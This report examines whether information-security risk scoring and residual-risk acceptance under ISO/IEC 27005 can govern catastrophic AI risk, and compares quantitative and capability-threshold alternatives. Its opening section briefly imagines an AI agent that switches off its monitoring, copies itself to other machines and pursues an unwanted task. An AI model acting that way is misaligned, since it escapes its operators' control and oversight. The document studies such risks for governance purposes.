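# Can probability-times-impact risk scoring and residual-risk acceptance govern catastrophic AI risk?

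## How information security scores, treats and accepts risk

Information-security teams, which protect an organisation's data and computer systems, routinely use probability-times-impact scoring to decide which risks the organisation must act on and which it may tolerate. They rate how likely each unwelcome event is and how much harm it would do, multiply the two ratings into a risk score, and compare the score with a limit that management set beforehand. If the score exceeds the limit, the team treats the risk, which means taking action to change it. A named person then accepts the residual risk, the part that remains after treatment. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar decision whenever they finish a model, since they can release it, release it with more safeguards, or hold it back.

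A catastrophic AI deployment risk is the chance that releasing a model, or using it inside the company that built it, leads to harm on the scale of a major disaster. Some of these risks come from misuse. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might get a model to supply the missing steps for growing and spreading a dangerous virus. Others come from loss of control, where the model acts against the wishes of the people running it. An AI agent on a company's network might switch off the monitoring that would have stopped it, copy itself to machines elsewhere and continue a task that nobody wants done. Neither kind of event has happened on a catastrophic scale, so there is no record of how often to expect one.

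Security teams can still express such a risk in the form they know, as a likelihood and an impact. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a rule that an AI system must not increase, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. It is harder to determine whether the rest of the security method can also be applied to such a risk.

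### The standard and where it comes from

ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is the international guidance on the method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly, and the current edition, the fourth, dates from October 2022. It explains how to assess and treat information security risks, which a sister standard, ISO/IEC 27001, requires organisations to do. A firm that wants a certificate is certified against 27001, which lists the requirements for an information security management system, the standing arrangement of policies, people and checks through which an organisation protects its information.

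ISO 31000, a general framework for managing any kind of risk in any organisation, underlies both. ISO/IEC present 27005 as an adaptation of its principles to information security, and 27005 follows its process and vocabulary closely. Both 27005 and ISO 31000 define risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, although in information security it is usually bad. IsecT, a consultancy that follows these standards, calls the definition "somewhat unhelpful" in its commentary *ISO/IEC 27005* (2025) and expects ISO's risk committee to revisit it.

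The objectives in that definition are the organisation's own. ISO/IEC similarly define a threat as the potential cause of an incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation. Harm to strangers can enter the assessment, since an organisation may choose or be legally obliged to adopt public safety as an objective, but it does not enter automatically.

### From context to a level of risk

The first step in the standard is context establishment. The organisation decides what the assessment will cover and gathers the relevant internal facts (strategy, staff, existing policies) and external ones (laws, contracts, the expectations of customers and regulators). It also sets its risk criteria, the "terms of reference against which the significance of a risk is evaluated". The most important of these is the risk acceptance criterion, the highest level of risk the organisation may take. Risk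 appetite is a related term for the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or keep. The acceptance criterion is set before anyone has seen a score because a team that set it afterwards could place it just above the risk of whatever it wanted to do.

The next step is to identify risks, and ISO/IEC contrast two ways of doing it. In the asset-based approach, a team goes through what the organisation owns and asks what could go wrong with each item. In the event-based approach, it starts from events that might happen and works out how they would unfold. Both approaches produce a set of risk scenarios, each a chain of events from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. For example, an employee opens a forged email, an intruder gets a password and steals the customer database, and a regulator imposes a fine. Teams may draw on historical data, theoretical analysis,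 expert opinion and the needs of interested parties. At this stage the organisation also names a risk owner for each risk, the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk".

*Operationalising Information Security Management* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology firm, describes an assessment team led by the firm's information security official. The other members are the head of IT, someone from IT operations and someone from IT audit. The team sets the scope of the assessment, which covers servers, routers, firewalls, administrators, documents and business records, and senior management approves it. They find vulnerabilities by reading security procedures and technical scan reports, and they list the safeguards already in place. The people, assets and safeguards are all internal to the firm, which is reasonable for a firm mainly concerned with its own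 systems.

Analysis then gives each risk two ratings, likelihood and consequence. Likelihood is the "chance of something happening". The definition deliberately lets a team measure it or judge it, and express it in words, as a probability or as a frequency over some period. ISO/IEC explain that they chose the broader term "likelihood" because English speakers tend to interpret "probability" as a narrow mathematical term. For practical purposes the two words are synonyms. Consequence, which most practitioners call impact, is the "outcome of an event affecting objectives". A note adds that any consequence can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects.

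An organisation must combine the two ratings into one level of risk. ISO/IEC define the level of risk as the "significance of a risk", expressed in terms of the "combination of consequences and their likelihood", which does not require multiplication. Multiplying rating points is common, but an organisation could also use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and impact categories along the other. Or it could calculate expected loss, the probability multiplied by the actual size of the loss in dollars or deaths.

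Multiplying likelihood by impact is a very common way to score risk, though. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, opens its risk rating method with the "standard risk model", in which risk equals likelihood times impact. CSA's *Cybersecurity risk assessment for CII*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, strongly encourages operators of critical information infrastructure to rate both on the same scale of 1 to 5, so that the agency can add up the results and spot risks that run across a sector or the whole country. The firm in *Operationalising Information Security Management* describes its score only as a function of impact and likelihood, with values from 1 to 100. An objection to multiplying rating points, however good, therefore applies to common practice and not to the definition in 27005, though critics of the method sometimes confuse the two.

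The points on a rating scale also need definitions. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* tells agencies to use quantitative methods if they have approved ones, and otherwise to define every category, because readers cannot tell from "high" or "medium" alone why a risk got its rating. For impact, it suggests defining the ends of the scale first, starting with the lowest impact of concern and the maximum credible impact. For likelihood, it suggests a period that matches the life of the system, so an agency that replaces its systems every five years asks what might happen in five years. A 5 × 5 matrix is the usual format.

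Under the same guidance, the lowest likelihood on the scale must be acceptable even for the highest impact. Otherwise, the New Zealand Government explains, every activity with a severe impact would exceed the organisation's risk appetite, even where the event would almost never occur. The rule is sensible for an ordinary agency, since almost any IT system could fail severely in some far-fetched way, and an agency that refused all such risks could not use IT systems.

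During evaluation, the team compares the results with the criteria. It can accept risks at or below the acceptance criterion, and the others need treatment, starting with the worst. If the team knows too little to decide, ISO/IEC advise another round of assessment, with a different scope or more expertise, before anyone spends money on safeguards.

### Treatment, approval and acceptance

ISO/IEC list several kinds of treatment. An organisation can avoid a risk by not starting or continuing the activity that creates it. It can remove the source of the risk, or change the likelihood or the consequences. It can share the risk with others through insurance or other contracts. It can also keep the risk by informed decision, so doing nothing counts as treatment if somebody chose it. General risk management also includes taking on risk to pursue an opportunity, but ISO/IEC leave this option out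 of information security. The omission makes sense for a firm defending its database, but fits less well with the release of an AI model, where the developer takes on risk because it expects a benefit.

For such a developer, avoiding the risk would mean not releasing the model. The definitions include this option, but according to IsecT, the treatment clause deals largely with security controls and barely mentions avoidance, sharing or acceptance. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a password rule, a backup or a filter on what a model will answer. A reader who follows the clause will therefore spend most of the time choosing safeguards for an activity that is going ahead.

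Once the organisation has chosen a kind of treatment, it works out all the controls it needs and compares them with the reference list in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 to see whether it has overlooked any. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out, and draws up a treatment plan. After carrying out the plan, it has to assess how well the treatment worked and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation must treat the risk again, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that this may take several rounds. In a note to the definition of a control, they also warn that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

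The risk owners approve the treatment plan, and then someone must accept the residual risk, the "risk remaining after risk treatment", which according to a note can include risk that nobody has identified. The 2022 edition gives this acceptance a separate clause. *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 main changes and implications*, published by PECB, a body that certifies security professionals, describes the change as a simplification that makes acceptance a single decision point after treatment. The definitions, however, describe acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and allow it without treatment, so a risk that scores below the criterion at the outset can go straight to acceptance.

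At the firm in *Operationalising Information Security Management*, the team calculates residual risk separately from the original risk and sends it on paper or electronically to the risk owner, who must approve it before the cycle can close. The firm treats scores from 1 to 19 as negligible and within its risk appetite, and scores from 20 to 39 as minor and within its tolerance. The New Zealand Government wants senior management to write down who has the authority to accept risk at each level, so that a junior manager cannot accept a severe risk.

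The people who sign off on a risk belong to the organisation or act for it. Others with a stake in the result may be consulted, which ISO/IEC describe as a two-way exchange before the decision. Consultation works "through influence rather than power" and is an input to the decision, "not joint decision making". For example, if a bank's customers dislike the level of risk the bank has accepted on their data, the process lets them say so but doesn't give them a vote.

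Accepted risks remain under monitoring and review. ISO/IEC divide the updating into two cycles. The strategic cycle runs at long intervals, or when something large changes, and revisits what the organisation has to protect, who might attack it, and what an attack would lead to. It can lead to entirely new assessments. The operational cycle is shorter and updates particular scenarios and their treatment. This arrangement assumes that the organisation will get the chance to revise. For most security risks it does, because a firm that loses money in a bad year survives and learns from it.

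### Standards for AI, and the losses the method was built for

AI has had its own pair of management standards since 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, much as 27001 does for information security, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk along the lines of ISO 31000. A company that already runs the security process would find the steps familiar. However, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these standards primarily address narrow AI systems, which are built for a limited task, and were largely drafted before general-purpose models arrived. An assessor can write down a narrow system's intended use, but with a general-purpose model must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues judge that the frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature.

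Ziosi and colleagues' review also keeps the general shape of ISO 31000, but for content it gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, in which risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. The review uses "mitigation" instead of "treatment" to exclude responses such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not reduce the harm. The security standard allows those responses, and transferring a risk through insurance does reduce the loss to the firm that holds the policy.

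That is reasonable for the losses that security teams mostly deal with, which are frequent and bounded. A large company sees forged emails every day and lost laptops every month, so it can check its ratings against its own and its insurers' records, and it will correct an overconfident rating within a few quarters. A very bad breach might ruin the firm, but it will rarely cost much more than the firm is worth. The firm also bears most of the cost, in repairs, fines and lost business, though customers whose records leak bear some of it too. The manager who signs for the residual risk is therefore gambling mainly with the employer's money, and the employer has agreed to that.

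Rough scores do little harm under these conditions. According to ISO/IEC, one benefit of 27005 is that it helps an organisation prioritise its security investments. For that purpose, scores only need to put a long list of risks in roughly the right order. If a few risks are misplaced, the firm wastes part of its budget and corrects the list the next year.

### Three invented risks

Suppose that a developer is about to release a frontier model and runs its risks through the process above. Every figure in what follows is invented, including the scales, and says nothing about how dangerous any real model is. The developer rates likelihood over one year and impact in dollars, with these points:

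| Points | Likelihood (chance per year) | Impact (loss if it happens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | below $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | above 50% | above $100 million |

Multiplying the points gives a score between 1 and 25. Under its acceptance criterion, the developer accepts risks that score 6 or less and treats those that score higher. Its team identifies three risks. Risk A is a leak of customer data, Risk B is a large cyberattack that criminals carry out with the model's help, and Risk C is a pandemic that somebody starts with the model's help.

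| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Points (likelihood × impact) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data leak | 30% | $5 million | 4 × 3 | 12 | treat |
| B: cyberattack aided by the model | 3% | $1 billion | 3 × 5 | 15 | treat first |
| C: pandemic aided by the model | 1 in 10,000 | one million deaths | 1 × 5 | 5 | accept |

The data leak needs treatment to bring its score low enough to accept. If the loss stays at $5 million, the developer must reduce the chance from 30% to below 1%, which gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6. Alternatively, it can reduce both the chance to below 10% and the loss to below $1 million, which also gives 6. Encryption, tighter access rights and keeping less data would all help, and security departments know how to do this kind of work.

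The cyberattack is harder to bring down to an acceptable score. Because its impact is rated 5, its likelihood rating must fall to 1, which means cutting the chance from 3% to below 0.1%, more than thirtyfold. Sharing the risk is an easier way to lower the score. If the developer rates only what it would have to pay, and an insurer covers all but $1 million, the impact rating drops from 5 to 2 and the score from 15 to 6. The hospitals and companies under attack would still suffer just as much. The developer could rule out this lower score by counting the whole harm, whoever bears it, as the table's billion-dollar figure does.

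The pandemic's likelihood of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, is well inside the lowest category, so it is rated 1. The impact scale is in dollars and the harm is in lives, but a million deaths exceed $100 million at any value above $100 a life, so the impact gets the highest rating, 5. The score is 1 × 5 = 5, which is below the criterion. The risk owner may therefore accept the risk of a million deaths without any treatment, while the data leak still needs encryption.

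Any criterion that follows the New Zealand guidance would produce the same result as the 6 used here. The guidance requires the lowest likelihood to be acceptable for the highest impact. On a 5 × 5 scale with multiplication, that pairing scores 5, so a developer who obeys the rule must set the criterion at 5 or higher, and the pandemic risk will be accepted. The developer in the example has applied the method correctly, though whether a score of this kind can rank rare catastrophes at all is disputed.

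Suppose the developer decides to treat the pandemic risk anyway. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens and adds a separate filter to block conversations that the model should have refused. It assumes that each safeguard stops 90% of attempts and that the two work independently, so the filter also stops 90% of the attempts that get past the model. One attempt in a hundred then gets past both. If the chance of a pandemic falls in the same proportion, it goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per year. The likelihood rating was already 1, so the score is still 5.

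## The case for keeping the method and replacing scores with measured quantities

A pandemic's risk score can stay the same even when safeguards make the pandemic a hundred times less likely. Some researchers blame the rating points for this and think the rest of the process is sound. They would keep its steps but replace likelihood points with probabilities, and impact points with deaths or dollars.

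On the same invented figures, the data leak has an expected loss of $1.5 million a year (30% of $5 million) and the cyberattack $30 million (3% of $1 billion). The pandemic has an expected loss of 100 lives a year, which the safeguards reduce to one, so their effect is visible in the figures. At $1 million a life, far less than US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the pandemic's expected loss before safeguards is $100 million a year, which moves it from the bottom of the list to the top.

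### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Expected loss is still a single number, which can leave out what matters most about a rare disaster. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick made this point in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the paper that gave quantitative risk assessment its standard definition of risk. They argued that an analyst describing a risk has to say what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩ with its probability and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

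An analyst can draw the set as a curve. The horizontal axis shows the size of the harm, and the curve's height at any point is the chance of a harm at least that large. The analyst finds this chance by adding up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. Suppose one technology kills exactly 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected loss of 100 lives a year. The first curve stays at a probability of 1 up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero, while the second stays at 1 in 10,000 out to a million deaths. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence because multiplying the two gives the disaster and the yearly toll the same risk.

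They also allowed for analysts who are unsure where the curve lies. Such an analyst draws several curves and states how much confidence to place in each. This takes much more work than filling in a cell of a risk matrix, most of it spent finding the scenarios and their probabilities.

### Two kinds of tree

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction into a hazard (a model with dangerous capabilities), an event (the release of an agent such as a virus) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin maps the steps between these stages without quantifying them. Engineers commonly use event trees and fault trees to quantify such steps.

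An event tree starts from something that sets a chain in motion and follows it forward, branching wherever a step can succeed or fail. Take the invented pandemic risk again, without safeguards. Suppose that five people a year make a serious attempt to get a model's help with a dangerous virus. One in five gets usable help, and one in a hundred of those manages to grow the virus and release it. That makes one release per hundred years (5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year). The last branch concerns how far it spreads:

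| Outcome of a release | Share of releases | Frequency per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not spread | 90% | 9 in 1,000 | none |
| Local outbreak | 9% | 9 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Pandemic | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | one million |

The rows are Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and they give two points on the curve. The annual chance of at least 100 deaths is 1 in 1,000, counting the outbreak and the pandemic together, and the annual chance of at least a million deaths is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who doubts the second figure can point to the branch they think is wrong.

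A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the event is that a would-be attacker gets help that the safeguards should have blocked. This could happen if the model's refusal training and the separate filter both fail, which is an AND gate. If each has a 0.1 chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The attacker could also obtain a stolen copy of the model with the safeguards removed. Suppose the chance of that is 0.02. Either route is enough, which is an OR gate. If the routes are independent, the chance of the event is the sum minus the overlap: 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0298, or about 3%.

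The chance of a pandemic fell to 1 in a million a year with the two safeguards alone, but it falls only to about 3 in a million once the tree includes the theft route. Two thirds of the remaining risk comes through the stolen copy, so a third filter would reduce it only a little, and better security around the model's files would reduce it more.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which joins the two kinds of tree, gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out to apply it to general-purpose models and acknowledge that some of it fits badly. An assessor can't split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system might also discover and exploit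 new ways to fail, which a grid can't do. They compare the task, for a traditional assessor, to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Under this proposal, assessors first work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use, and ask what harm each could lead to. This keeps them from assessing only widely discussed risks. They then trace the causal paths from each item to harm in society, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm. For each path they estimate likelihood and severity and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

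Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors who have little or no historical data to choose a probability band rather than an exact figure. A band is typically an order of magnitude wide, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The bands resemble the categories of a risk matrix, but they are in real units and can extend down as many powers of ten as the risk requires. In the invented pandemic example, the developer's safeguards would move the risk down two bands.

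### From an estimate to a decision

A developer needs a decision rule as well as a risk estimate to decide whether to release a model. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, supply one in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). They object that few of developers' existing safety policies state how much risk is too much. Without such a limit, they warn, risk can keep rising as models improve while safeguards become less and less adequate.

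They call the limit a risk tolerance, a risk acceptance criterion expressed as a probability and a harm, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. When nobody can quantify the harm, a described scenario can replace the figure. Their example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They say that in the long run the tolerance should be a product of probability and severity, which would bring back the problem that Kaplan and Garrick pointed out. Their examples avoid this problem because each sets a maximum probability for a specific harm, which fixes one point on the curve.

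Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a pandemic, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into indicators that a developer can test. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a model's performance on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator does the same for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they stop. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold that the safeguards must meet if the model reaches the risk threshold.

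The tolerance and the two thresholds constrain one another, so fixing any two determines the third. In the invented example, the relation is

risk without safeguards × share of attempts that get through ≤ tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance for a pandemic is 1 in 100,000 a year, and a model that scores 60% on a biology test carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop at least 90% of attempts. If the next model scores 80% and the risk without safeguards rises to 1 in 1,000, they must stop at least 99%. If the best available safeguards stop only 95%, the developer may release only models whose risk without safeguards is at most 1 in 5,000. Campos and colleagues think this last case is the realistic one, since developers have few effective safeguards against the worst risks and can mainly adjust how capable a model they build. A developer that cannot reach the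 required control threshold has to stop development until it can.

The relation depends on a risk model that connects the test score to the risk, and Campos and colleagues would build it partly from expert judgement. For example, experts could be asked in a survey which cybersecurity tasks an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a benchmark whose score can be tied to real-world risk. Most of this preparation can happen before the final training run, so that only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers remain once the model exists.

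For governance, Campos and colleagues add an owner for each risk, board oversight, and an audit function independent enough to challenge decisions. A security manager would recognise almost all of their approach. The largest change is that they define risk tolerance as the risk society is willing to accept. They think regulators should set it, as aviation regulators do for crashes, and that developers should set and publish their own until then.

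### Nine models of cybercrime

How well this works depends on whether anyone can produce the numbers. The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI project. The team built nine models of cyberattacks, from an amateur who redirects invoices by email to a state that steals missile designs. Each model starts with a scenario that has a specific attacker, target and method. The team then set a baseline, which is the yearly loss if attackers got no useful help from AI. They chose benchmarks to represent AI capability, asked experts how each level of capability would change the model's inputs, and combined the answers into a distribution of yearly losses.

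The loss in every model is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For a gang of about ten people that uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and medium-sized firms, the baseline inputs include these:

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
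|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom cost per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The chance of success is the product of the chances of each step in an attack, with the steps defined using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its software once inside, a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on through nine uncertain steps, for an overall chance of 6.4%. The baseline loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

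Readers can inspect all the working behind the inputs, and some of it is weakly supported. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal groups and individuals that rent ransomware from larger operators. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person teams and that 40% of those teams attack firms of the right size. They then use survey figures on criminals' methods to reduce the remaining 80 to about ten. They estimated a gang's yearly attempts in three ways, getting 150 from its working capacity, 350 from reported successes and 400 from the income it would need to stay motivated, and settled on 200. The two higher estimates both assume a success rate of about 10%, so they are not independent of the model that uses them.

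One check against outside data was encouraging. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the model's gangs do, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. That is close for a chain of rough guesses, although errors in different factors could have cancelled out.

The effect of AI was harder to estimate because no data connect a benchmark score to a gang's success rate. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each input and each level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then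 discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware model alone required 50 such judgements from each expert, which is weeks or months of work.

For the other eight models, the team therefore replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The team then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input from one expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times.

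The simulated experts also gave estimates for the ransomware model, which can be compared with the human experts' estimates. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts put the yearly loss between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), with a most likely value of $103 million. With an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the human experts expected much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, and differed mainly on quantities such as the number of attackers.

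In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with the AI of the time than without it. It was lower in the other two, which covered ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But Murray and colleagues found that the language model had often given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even if the actual risk has not changed. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the estimating procedure.

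Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They think the models are already useful for comparisons, such as finding which steps of an attack AI helps with most and therefore where defenders should spend money. Security teams use rating points for roughly the same purpose, but the reasoning behind these models can be inspected.

Murray and colleagues also list gaps that matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary crime. Experts gave ranges around an average loss and were not asked separately about extreme outcomes, although in some cases rare, enormous losses could make up much of the expected harm. The paper suggests modelling those extremes separately, and notes that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is what Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows. An attack that nobody has yet tried has a baseline of zero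 attackers and zero attempts, so multiplying that baseline cannot produce an estimate of the risk AI adds. The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, so they cannot yet show how much risk a particular safeguard removes.

Ransomware is a favourable case for measurement because thousands of attacks are recorded each year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concedes that loss of control is by definition unprecedented, and concludes that the first models of such risks must rely heavily on expert judgement. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants as evidence that this can work. But reactors are far more familiar than AI systems that evade their operators, and the reliability of expert judgement about such systems is disputed.

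### Tiers, buffers and the European code

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss where such numbers belong. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. A risk tier is a category of expected harm, with the responses to a model in that category fixed and known before the model exists. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for fairly insignificant harm the corresponding figures might be 85% and 95%.

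Once the tiers are defined numerically, a developer can work with a risk budget. It estimates how much risk each possible safeguard removes and what the safeguard costs, then chooses any combination that brings the model down to an acceptable tier. Caputo and colleagues expect this to encourage cheaper and better safeguards. They also mention a stricter alternative, in which a regulator prescribes the safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. They think this may be preferable while the science is young or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

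Because every estimate has some error, the memo recommends safety buffers. A model estimated to be just below a boundary should be treated as above it. The buffer should be wider where measurement is worse, and also in higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm.

The participants did not think numbers would work everywhere. Numbers suit cybersecurity because incidents are common and organisations report them, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones and serve as a warning. For loss of control, the range of possible outcomes is so wide that even the severity is hard to estimate. Where the error bars are unacceptably large, the memo instead uses tiers that describe scenarios in words, and where that fails too, tiers defined by what a model can do. This approach is sensible, but it leaves supporters of measured quantities with the fewest measurements for some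 of the gravest risks.

The European Union has written much of the same sequence into official guidance. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning the large-scale risks that come with such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes one way to fulfil those duties. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

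Under the Code, a developer models how each risk could come about, then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, using numbers, words or both. A matrix cell reading "unlikely, high impact" is therefore allowed, as is a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The Code still gives developers some reason to choose more exact forms, because signatories recognise that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. If quantitative models like those of Murray and colleagues became the state of the art, a matrix in words would be harder to defend.

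The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the next step, acceptance. Signatories specify acceptance criteria, determine whether the model's risks meet them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. For the four named risks, the criteria are measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must define these tiers by the model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around. The Code therefore keeps the order of the security process almost unchanged, but it lets a developer define the decisive limit by what a model can do, without stating an acceptable probability of harm.

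Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report with their risk analysis before placing a model on the market, according to law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

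Those requirements have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them for the first year, so its AI Office collected information from providers and discussed with them how to improve their assessments. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since August 2, 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When enforcement began, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. A regulator can now ask a developer to justify its estimate, which no outsider could compel a firm to do under ISO/IEC 27005.

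### False precision

The most obvious objection to using quantities is that they look more certain than they are. A figure of $102 million a year seems measured, even though several of its inputs are guesses. Executives who would question the word "moderate" may not question a figure, and a developer under commercial pressure can adjust a few uncertain inputs until the result falls below the limit. The danger is greatest for catastrophes, because there is no yearly record of losses to reveal a bad estimate.

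Supporters of measured quantities accept that the estimates are rough, and have tried to show this with wide bands, distributions and safety buffers. Their main reply is that a developer that releases a model with a certain set of safeguards has judged the remaining risk to be low enough, whether or not it states an estimate. Campos and colleagues observe that developers already set a risk tolerance through their choice of safeguards, and that outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is. Murray and colleagues add that published figures allow experts to find exactly where they disagree. A police analyst who thinks there are 30 ransomware gangs of the relevant kind, rather than 10, can correct that one input and see the estimated yearly loss triple, which isn't possible with a rating of "moderate".

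The reply is a convincing argument for writing estimates down, but it does less to show that a developer can base decisions on them. Suppose a regulator had set a limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' most likely figure, $103 million, is well below that limit, but their 95th percentile, $1.75 billion, is well above it. A rule based on the most likely value would permit release and one based on the 95th percentile would forbid it, so with a range this wide, the choice of percentile largely determines the decision.

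## The case for capability thresholds and safety arguments instead of risk scores

A developer doesn't have to choose a percentile if its release decision doesn't depend on an estimate of loss. Most frontier developers take this approach. They first test what a model can do and leave the chance of harm, which they mostly cannot test, until later. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Once a model reaches a threshold, someone has to argue from evidence that the safeguards are good enough. Risk scores play little part in this, although one developer multiplies three ratings together.

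METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically intend to test a model hard enough to bring out its full abilities and to repeat the tests at stated times. They also commit to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

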